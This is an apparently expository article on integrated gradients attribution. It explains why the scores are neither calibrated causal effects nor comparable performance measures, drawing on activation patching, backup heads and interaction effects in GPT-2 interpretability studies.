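# Integrated gradients: why attribution scores are neither calibrated causal effects nor comparable measures of performance

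## How integrated gradients scores features

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for dividing a neural network's output on one input among that input's features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. Interpretability researchers have since applied the same formula to units inside language models.

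Integrated gradients treats a network as a function $F$ that turns a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into one number. The list might hold the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, or the values in one row of a table. Most networks return many numbers, so the user picks one as the output metric to explain, such as the probability of the label "cat". The attribution problem is to give each feature $x_i$ a score for its contribution to $F(x)$.

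IG also needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of the features, because a contribution can only be measured relative to some alternative. The scores depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image for image networks and all-zero word vectors for text.

For a linear model the usual practice is to multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, and the nearest substitute is the gradient: the list of slopes $\partial F/\partial x_i$, each the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ moves a little and the others stay put. A slope is a local fact, though, and it can differ wildly between the baseline and the input. IG averages it over the whole distance:

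$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. All the features change together, so at $\alpha = 0.3$ every pixel has covered 30% of the distance from black to its real brightness. The integral is the average slope of the output metric with respect to feature $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from baseline to input. The score is their product, in the units of the output metric.

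For $F(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, the slopes are 3 and −2 everywhere, so the scores are $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $1 \times (-2) = -2$. They sum to 4, which equals the rise in output from 5 to 9. Neither score includes the constant 5.

The method was motivated by functions that flatten out. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. This function rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and is flat afterwards. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Although $x$ is the only feature, the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so any score based on it is also 0. IG instead averages the slope over the points $2\alpha$ on the line from baseline to input. The slope is 1 while $\alpha < 1/2$ and 0 afterwards, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this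 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

### Completeness

In both examples the scores add up to the change in the output. This property is completeness, and the proof is short. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point of the line, so that $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

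Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives $g(1) - g(0)$. On the right, each term becomes one IG score. Hence

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

A ReLU has no slope at zero, so completeness needs assumptions about such kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that $F$ is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this is too weak, because Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1 with slope zero almost everywhere. They proved completeness for functions with bounded steepness, provided that slopes exist at almost every point of the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example where slopes don't exist on the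 line. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the line runs entirely along the kink, so IG does not exist.

Completeness is a single equation that fixes only the signed sum of the scores, and an image may have ten thousand of them. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. The smaller variable is $x_1$ all along the line, so IG gives it a score of 1 and gives $x_2$ zero. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order, gives them 1/2 each. Both pairs of scores sum to 1, so both satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective".

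Completeness also doesn't limit how large the scores get. With $F = 100x_1 - 99x_2$ and the input $(1,1)$, the scores are 100 and −99, so their absolute values sum to 199 even though the output rises by only 1 from the baseline. With $F = x_1$, the output rises by the same amount, but the absolute values sum to 1.

Percentages based on completeness need the same care. In the chemistry model, Sundararajan and colleagues found that bonded atom pairs made up 46% of the prediction score for one molecule, and all other pairs −3%. These are net figures, so the −3% could mean either that the unbonded pairs hardly mattered or that they had large positive and negative scores that nearly cancelled.

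Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". This is a fair claim about the total, but it holds for a single score only when just one feature differs from the baseline. The other features then score zero, so that feature's score must equal the whole change in the model's output.

### The axioms and the uniqueness dispute

So something other than completeness has to justify the particular split. Sundararajan and colleagues did not think experiments could do it. If a model's output drops after someone scrambles the top-scoring pixels, the pixels may have mattered, or the scrambled image may simply look like nothing the network met in training. They found no test that could separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or an artefact of the perturbation. They argued from axioms instead:

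- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this in the ReLU example.
- Dummy: a feature on which $F$ does not depend scores zero.
- Linearity: the scores for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times the scores for $F$ plus $b$ times the scores for $G$.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however different their wiring.
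- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes $F$, and the two have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline, they get equal scores.

IG satisfies all of these, mostly by inspection, because slopes add up and depend on nothing but the function.

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues also made a bolder claim, that IG is essentially the only method that satisfies the axioms. They argued for it in two steps, neither of which has held up as stated. First, they claimed that only path methods, which integrate slopes along some route from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on cost sharing, the economics of splitting a joint bill. Second, they claimed that only the straight-line route, which IG uses, preserves symmetry. They did allow that averages over several routes, such as Shapley–Shubik,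 also satisfy the axioms.

Friedman's theorem is about sharing costs, where more demand never lowers the bill and nobody's share is negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks, because a network's output can fall as a feature rises. Its counterexample is a method whose path doubles back on itself. This method satisfies all four axioms, but it can give a negative score for a function that never decreases in any feature, which no average of paths without backtracking can do. The paper repairs the claim by adding a fifth axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy all five axioms are exactly the averages of path methods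 whose paths never backtrack. These include both IG and Shapley–Shubik. The paper also extends the result to common ReLU networks under some technical conditions.

Lerma and Lucas disproved the claim that symmetry requires a straight path from the baseline to the input. Symmetry constrains two features only when they have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input. Otherwise the path can bend, and they gave an example. They called this counterexample artificial and saw no reason to abandon straight paths.

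Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved new uniqueness theorems to replace the old one. The closest to the original adds affine scale invariance, under which converting a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius does not change the scores. Among path methods whose paths never backtrack, IG is the only one with both that property and symmetry. Their other theorems single out IG without assuming a path method. One uses proportionality, which requires scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Another relies on comparing slopes across features, and a third combines a fixed rule for splitting products of variables with a continuity condition.

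These theorems are sound, but they leave open whether the axioms are desirable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for splitting bills than for explaining networks, and they think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist. Someone who accepts every axiom above may still not know how the output changes when one feature of a real input changes and the rest stay fixed.

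### Scoring features inside the network

IG can score a network's internal activations as well as its inputs. If we write $a$ for the vector of activations at some layer and $G(a)$ for the output metric that the rest of the network computes from $a$, we can apply IG to $G$ as we did to $F$.

The individual coordinates of $a$ rarely mean anything a person could name. Researchers therefore often rewrite the activation with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned stock. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the decomposition

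$$a = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $v_i$ is a fixed direction and $f_i$ is its strength on this input, the SAE latent. The vector $b$ is a constant bias, and $\varepsilon$ is the error term, whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The slope of the output in $f_i$ is the gradient of $G$ projected onto $v_i$, so a latent's score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{f_i} = (f_i - f'_i)\int_0^1 \nabla G\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\cdot v_i\,d\alpha$$

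If the baseline activation $a'$ has the same decomposition, the bias cancels, and the distance from $a'$ to $a$ is $\sum_i (f_i - f'_i)v_i + (\varepsilon - \varepsilon')$. Completeness holds for that whole distance. The latent scores plus the score of the error term sum to $G(a) - G(a')$, and the latent scores alone miss this total by exactly the error term's score. (If the baseline is the zero vector instead of zero latents and zero error, the bias needs a score too.)

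The error term can receive a large share of the attribution even when the SAE reconstructs well. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. As a toy example, suppose the activation is $a = (3, 1)$ and the SAE has no bias and one active latent, of strength 2.5 along $(1, 0)$. The error is then $(0.5, 1)$, which holds 12.5% of the activation's squared length. If the output is $G(a) = a_1 + 2a_2 = 5$ and the baseline is zero, the latent and the error term each score 2.5. The error term gets half of the total because the latent misses $a_2$ entirely, and $G$ gives $a_2$ twice the weight of $a_1$.

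Marks and colleagues accordingly give the error term a score of its own. Doing so takes some care in code. If the software computes the error as activation minus reconstruction, then raising a latent raises the reconstruction and lowers the error by the same amount, and the gradient for every latent comes out as zero. They block the gradient through the error to prevent this. (When they report the "completeness" of a circuit they mean something unrelated, namely how little of the model's behaviour remains once the circuit's complement has to work alone.)

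Another option is to drop the error from the function. *SCALAR* (2025) uses IG to score connections between the latents of two SAEs. It decodes the upstream latents, runs the result through the model and encodes the output into downstream latents. The scores are then complete for this spliced function, which differs from the original model by the missing error. *SCALAR* also states that the scores sum to the function's value at the input, which is true only if the function is zero at the baseline. Its global connection scores are root mean squares over 576 sampled activations, and they do not obey a sum rule because squaring removes the signs.

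A variant called conductance keeps the straight-line path at the network's input and tracks how much of the gradient flows through each internal unit. The internal activations then follow a curved path that may double back, and Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that such paths can be useful.

### Finite steps and the completeness gap

A computer cannot average a slope over infinitely many points, so in practice the integral becomes a sum over $m$ steps:

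$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

These approximate scores no longer sum exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, and the difference is called the completeness gap. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies IG to graph-based models of the Earth system, expresses this gap as a percentage of the true change in the prediction. In the ReLU example, five steps evaluate the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at two of these five points, so the score is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$ and the gap is 20%. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96.

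Sundararajan and colleagues reported that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, and advised adding steps when they don't. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Later work has used both fewer and more steps. *SCALAR* used 5 and Marks and colleagues used 10, while *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 for most of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

The gap is easy to compute, and *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that for smooth functions its size equals the error of the numerical integral. But this is only the error in the total, and errors in individual scores can cancel. For example, let $F = f(x_1) - f(x_2)$, with $f$ the same flattening function, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,2)$. The exact scores are 1 and −1, but five steps give 0.8 and −0.8, so the gap is zero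 even though both scores are off by 20%. For this reason, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tracks individual contributions separately when it splits an image classifier's output among 16,384 pathways through the network. It does so even though the total was already within 1% at the smallest number of steps tested.

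## What a calibrated causal effect would be

A feature's causal effect inside a model is how much the output changes when someone changes only that feature. The effect depends on the feature's new value and on the state of the rest of the network, so it is well defined only for a specific intervention.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this notion of cause to David Hume in 1748 and its formal version to David Lewis in 1973. On this view, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without the cause. Outside computers, what would have happened is hard to measure. For example, *MediPFN* (2026), a statistical method for estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, needs the average outcome for people who get the treatment while their intermediate variable keeps the value it would have had without treatment.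 Nobody can observe such people, so the estimate depends on assumptions. In a neural network, the experimenter can overwrite the intermediate value and observe the output.

The result is an effect on the model's prediction, not on the real-world outcome. Suppose a model predicts lung disease using a table entry for stained fingers. Changing that entry from yes to no may lower the predicted risk considerably, because smokers often have stained fingers, but cleaning the patient's hands would not change the actual risk.

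### Removal, addition and group effects

Take the function $F$, input $x$ and baseline $x'$ as before, and write $x_{-i}$ for all the features except feature $i$. Two effects of the feature are then

$$R_i = F(x) - F(x'_i, x_{-i}), \qquad A_i = F(x_i, x'_{-i}) - F(x')$$

The removal effect $R_i$ is the fall in the output when feature $i$ changes from its input value to its baseline value and the other features stay at their input values. The addition effect $A_i$ is the rise in the output when feature $i$ changes from its baseline value to its input value and the others stay at their baseline values. Both effects can also be defined for a group of features by changing all of them at once. For the group of all features, both equal the total change $F(x) - F(x')$.

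These effects can come apart even with two features. The table uses the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$.

| Function | Removal effect of each feature | Addition effect of each feature | Removal effect of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The product is a logical AND, so removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, and adding one alone leaves it at 0. The function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ is a logical OR, in which either feature is enough to make the output 1. The two removal effects sum to 2 for AND and to 0 for OR, although adding both features raises the output by 1 in each case. IG gives each feature a single score, which cannot equal both the effect of removing the feature and the effect of adding it alone when the two differ.

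### Calibration, ranking and sign

A score is calibrated for a given intervention if it equals, on average, the effect of that intervention. The best-fitting line on a plot of measured effect against score then has slope one and passes through the origin.

Suppose three features score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and removing them one at a time lowers the output by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The scores correlate perfectly with the drops and have the right order and signs. But the slope of drop against score is one half, so anyone who reads 0.4 as the drop in output from removing the first feature expects twice the actual drop. Halving every score would correct these three, but it would take more interventions to find out whether halving also works for other features.

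Scores can have a slope of one against the removal effects and still be miscalibrated. If the effects are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15 have a slope of one, but each is 0.1 too high. Calibrated scores can also be wrong for individual features. If two features both score 0.2 and their removal effects are 0 and 0.4, the average effect matches the score, but each score is off by 0.2.

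Correct ranking is a weaker requirement than calibration. Researchers often measure it with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the two orderings, so cubing every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Correct signs are a weaker requirement still. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would have the right signs for effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, but would rank them in reverse order. A good ranking may be enough for someone choosing ten attention heads to study, but the claim that a head contributes 0.4 to a logit requires calibration.

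### Activation patching

For features inside a network, researchers usually measure effects by activation patching, in which they replace an internal activation with its value from another run and record the change in the output metric. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with one activation, such as the output of a single layer, replaced by the saved one. If the logit of "Rome" falls and that of "Paris" rises, the layer carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English statements about a location, so the test will miss components that deal only with the language or the topic.

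Projects differ in what they use to overwrite an activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that some use zeros, others the average over a dataset, and others the value from another input. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with zeros. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later parts of a model may rely on a component's average output as a constant, so they used averages instead.

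These replacements also differ in strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on one scale. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, let $m$ be the midpoint of a unit's two activations and $\Delta$ the difference, partner minus original. Setting the unit to the value $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the unit keeps its normal value, and at $\lambda = -1$ it takes its value from the partner prompt. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -2$ and changes its activation by 3, whereas a swap changes it by 2. If the activations were 11 and 9, setting the neuron to zero would correspond to $\lambda = -10$ and change its activation by 11, while a swap would still change it by 2. Because the size of the intervention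 relative to a swap varies between pairs, a score calibrated to swaps will not be calibrated to setting neurons to zero.

The experimenter must also choose which run receives the patch. In noising, the experimenter copies an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt and sees what breaks. In denoising, the experimenter copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one and sees what recovers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, defines activation patching as denoising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance.

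With the corrupted run as the baseline, noising measures a removal effect and denoising measures an addition effect. Other features keep their values only if they are computed before the patched component or in parallel with it. The model recomputes everything downstream, so those features may change in response.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noising and denoising are not symmetric. In their made-up example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron uses the combination to predict "Prize". Noising finds both the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's saved activation already reflects both words, whereas restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" corrupted.

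### Natural and pure indirect effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the size of the gap between noising and denoising. Write $a$ for the clean prompt, $a'$ for the corrupted one and $M$ for the component under test. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output metric when the model runs on the clean prompt with that component's activation taken from the corrupted run. Noising then gives the natural indirect effect (NIE) and denoising the pure indirect effect (PIE):

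$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves an interaction term,

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

so that NIE = PIE + INT. For the logical AND above, the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, and for the logical OR it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. The term measures how far the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is carrying.

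The term "natural indirect effect" has more than one definition. Judea Pearl, who introduced it in 2001, defined it with the treatment switched off, which is the PIE in this notation. *MediPFN* defines it with the treatment on, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues do. Two papers can therefore correctly report different numbers for "the natural indirect effect" of the same component.

To see how much this matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head in several language models, in both directions, without gradient approximations. They averaged each head's NIE and PIE over many prompt pairs and computed the Spearman correlation between the two lists. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural.

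Results on the indirect-object task were more mixed. Wang and colleagues had built it from sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should supply "Mary". The output metric is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15. On a task about comparing years, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in the much larger GPT-2 XL.

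Vaidyanathan and colleagues also explain why close prompts agree. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. If the output metric is a smooth function of the activations, then

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is small when either change is small, and zero when the rest of the network acts linearly in that region. This is bad news for some benchmarks. Researchers often test their methods on transformers that a compiler has built from short programs, and in 99 of 129 of these the interaction was essentially zero for every component. A method can do well on them without ever facing the difficulty.

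Even a rank correlation of 0.996 doesn't mean the two effects have the same size. With the unrelated-name prompts, their sizes in GPT-2 small often differ greatly. The table gives averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, in units of the logit difference, which averages about 3.6 on clean prompts.

| Head | Role in the task | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name to the output | 0.294 | 2.575 |
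| L9H6 | copies the right name to the output | −0.473 | 1.085 |
| L8H6 | steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | 1.214 | −0.021 |
| L5H5 | helps to detect the repetition | 1.082 | 0.020 |

Head L9H9 has the largest PIE of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest NIE. Head L5H5 has almost no PIE, because the chain of heads it supports depends on a repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has none. For L9H6, even the sign of the effect depends on the direction of patching. Restoring the head helps on the corrupted prompt, but removing it from the clean run also makes the model favour the right name more strongly, so no single score for L9H6 can have the correct sign for both interventions.

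These are also averages over effects that vary widely. For 22 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues assigned to the circuit for this task, the spread of the PIE across prompt pairs was larger than its average. Even a score that matched the average perfectly would therefore be a poor guide to the effect on a single prompt.

### Overdetermination and backup heads

A removal effect near zero does not show that something is irrelevant. In a standard philosophical example that Mueller borrows, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if we remove either rock, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The logical OR has the same structure, and so do two neurons that feed a third one already near its ceiling.

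Wang and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They had identified three name mover heads, including L9H9 and L9H6, that copy the correct name to the output. When they removed all three at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, now did the copying. Mueller classes this as preemption, where the active cause suppresses a spare one. Preemption is easier to detect than two simultaneous causes, because removing the active cause reveals the spare.

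The weights alone also provide evidence that such heads can copy names. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) searched the weights of every head in GPT-2 small for name copying, without removing any heads. It found the three name movers and 21 others, six of which Wang and colleagues had listed as backups.

Wang and colleagues described four of their eight backup heads as close copies of the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found that three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. They patched in activations from a corrupted prompt, whereas the earlier work had used averages. A less similar backup head, L10H2, behaves more like a real substitute, because the effect of removing it rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are gone. Another backup head, L11H2, goes from hurting performance on the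 task to helping it.

Compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of what the removed component had contributed. They describe backup heads as jumping into action, which Ahmad and colleagues dispute. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference and a later head always subtracts 70% of that contribution. Removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the logit difference falls by 0.3. It would also fall by 0.3 if a spare head switched on after the removal and added 0.7.

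A single removal can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing a range of doses can. The response of a spare that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough, while the response of a unit that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of the 81 downstream units that the intervention could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well. Of the ten heads they could reach in the circuit mapped by Wang and colleagues, seven fitted a line, and all seven opposed the signal. This is decent evidence against a sudden switch, but it comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that another smooth curve might fit as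 well as a line.

Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where each of several causes usually has some measurable effect. Later work on group effects is consistent with this. In the year-comparison task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing one early layer of GPT-2 small lowered the output metric by 0.374 and removing another lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 sum of the separate effects, so the layers overlap, but neither completely hides the other's effect.

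The discrepancy can go the other way too. In the indirect-object task, removing the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit works but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that a group effect equals the sum of the single removal effects plus one interaction term for each subset of two or more members, which for 26 heads means more than 67 million interactions.

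Restoring single heads has the same problem as removing them. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) disabled sets of heads in language models and then restored heads. The damaged models answered a median of 4 out of 15 questions correctly, and 8 with every head restored. Restoring the best single head raised the median to only 5.5.

Training can also change these effects. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked two attention heads that help Pythia-14M, a very small language model, distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. At step 2,000 of training, removing both heads did much more damage than removing either one alone. By the end of training, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

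Even "removal" can mean two things. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared removing a set of retrieval heads altogether with cutting only their direct input to selected later heads. The backup heads among those later heads contributed more after full removal, but their contribution barely changed or fell slightly after the cut.

An attribution score can be calibrated only against a specific intervention. The intervention is defined by which component or group is replaced, what replaces it and along which paths, and whether the rest of the model runs on the clean or the corrupted prompt. For example, a score of 0.3 for head L9H9 would almost exactly match the effect measured by noising but would be less than an eighth of the effect measured by denoising.

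## How integrated gradients divides joint effects

IG scores must sum to the whole change in the output (completeness), and part of that change usually comes from features acting together. IG therefore divides this joint part among the features, and the division determines how far each score is from the feature's removal and addition effects.

Some functions have no joint part. A function is additive if it is a sum of functions of one feature each, $F(x) = c + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$, where each $h_i$ may be curved. The slope in feature $i$ then depends on $x_i$ alone, and IG averages it into $h_i(x_i) - h_i(x'_i)$. The output changes by the same amount when feature $i$ changes alone, whatever values the other features have. So

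$$\mathrm{IG}_i = R_i = A_i = h_i(x_i) - h_i(x'_i)$$

For $x_1^2 + 3x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, the IG scores are 4 and 3. Removing the first feature lowers the output by 4, removing the second lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 7. The scores are calibrated here because they equal the effects of removal, but interactions between features can break this equality.

### The midpoint rule for quadratic functions

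The simplest functions with interactions are quadratics. Let $d_i = x_i - x'_i$ be the distance feature $i$ travels from the baseline. Any quadratic then has the form

$$F(x' + d) = F(x') + \sum_i \left(b_i d_i + q_i d_i^2\right) + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\, d_i d_j$$

The first sum contains terms with one feature each, and the second contains the cross terms. The cross terms that contain feature $i$ sum to $C_i = \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij} d_i d_j$.

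Adding feature $i$ alone to the baseline produces no cross terms, because every other $d_j$ is zero. Removing it from the full input takes away its own terms and all its cross terms. Hence

$$A_i = b_i d_i + q_i d_i^2, \qquad R_i = A_i + C_i$$

For IG, the slope in feature $i$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $b_i + 2\alpha q_i d_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij} d_j$. The average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is one half, so multiplying the average slope by $d_i$ gives

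$$\mathrm{IG}_i = b_i d_i + q_i d_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} C_i$$

The removal effect therefore exceeds the IG score by half the sum of the feature's cross terms, and the IG score lies midway between the two effects:

$$R_i - \mathrm{IG}_i = \tfrac{1}{2} C_i, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_i + R_i)$$

A feature's IG score is guaranteed to equal the midpoint of its noising and denoising effects only if the function is quadratic, or a quadratic plus functions of single features. Language models are not quadratic, so the IG score of head L9H9 in GPT-2 small need not be near 1.43, the midpoint of that head's noising and denoising effects.

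Even for a quadratic, the midpoint does not determine the removal effect. For $x_1x_2 + k(x_1 - x_2)^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the second term and its slopes are zero everywhere on the line between the two points, so both features score 1/2 for every value of $k$. But the removal effect of each feature is $1 - k$, which is 1 for $k = 0$, 0 for $k = 1$ and −4 for $k = 5$.

### Four worked functions

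All four functions in this table have a baseline of zero. Each pair of numbers gives the value for $x_1$ and then for $x_2$.

| Function and input | Removal effects | Addition effects | IG scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
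| $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ | −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

For the product, the slope in $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which rises from 0 to 1 along the line and averages 1/2. So IG gives each feature half of the cross term, whereas the effect of removing either feature includes all of it.

For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the sum reaches 1 halfway along the line. The slope in each feature is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each feature scores 1/2. Removing either feature alone leaves the sum at 1, so the output doesn't change. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls this kind of flattening the saturation problem. IG does give both features nonzero scores, but they are the same scores as in the product, where removing either feature reduces the output to 0.

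For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, IG assigns $x_2$ a score of zero, even though deleting either feature takes the output from 1 to 0. The midpoint of the removal and addition effects is 1/2 for both features, but IG doesn't assign that value to either.

In the last function, the score for $x_1$ even has the wrong sign as an estimate of the effect of removing it. The slope in $x_1$ is $1 - 1.5\alpha$, which averages 0.25, so the score is positive. Both features raise the output over the first two thirds of the line and lower it over the rest, but the early gains outweigh the later losses. The output at $(1,1)$ is 0.5, and without $x_1$ it would be 1, so removing $x_1$ raises the output by 0.5. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) also warns that a positive score does not in general mean that increasing the feature will increase the output. Here, a small increase in $x_1$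 from $(1,1)$ lowers the output, since the slope there is −0.5.

### Splitting a product by its exponents

IG follows a simple rule for products of powers. Let $V = x_1^{m_1} x_2^{m_2} \cdots x_n^{m_n}$, with baseline zero, and let $M$ be the sum of the exponents. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, the slope in $x_i$ is $m_i \alpha^{M-1} V / x_i$. So

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{m_i\, \alpha^{M-1}\, V}{x_i}\, d\alpha = \frac{m_i}{M}\, V$$

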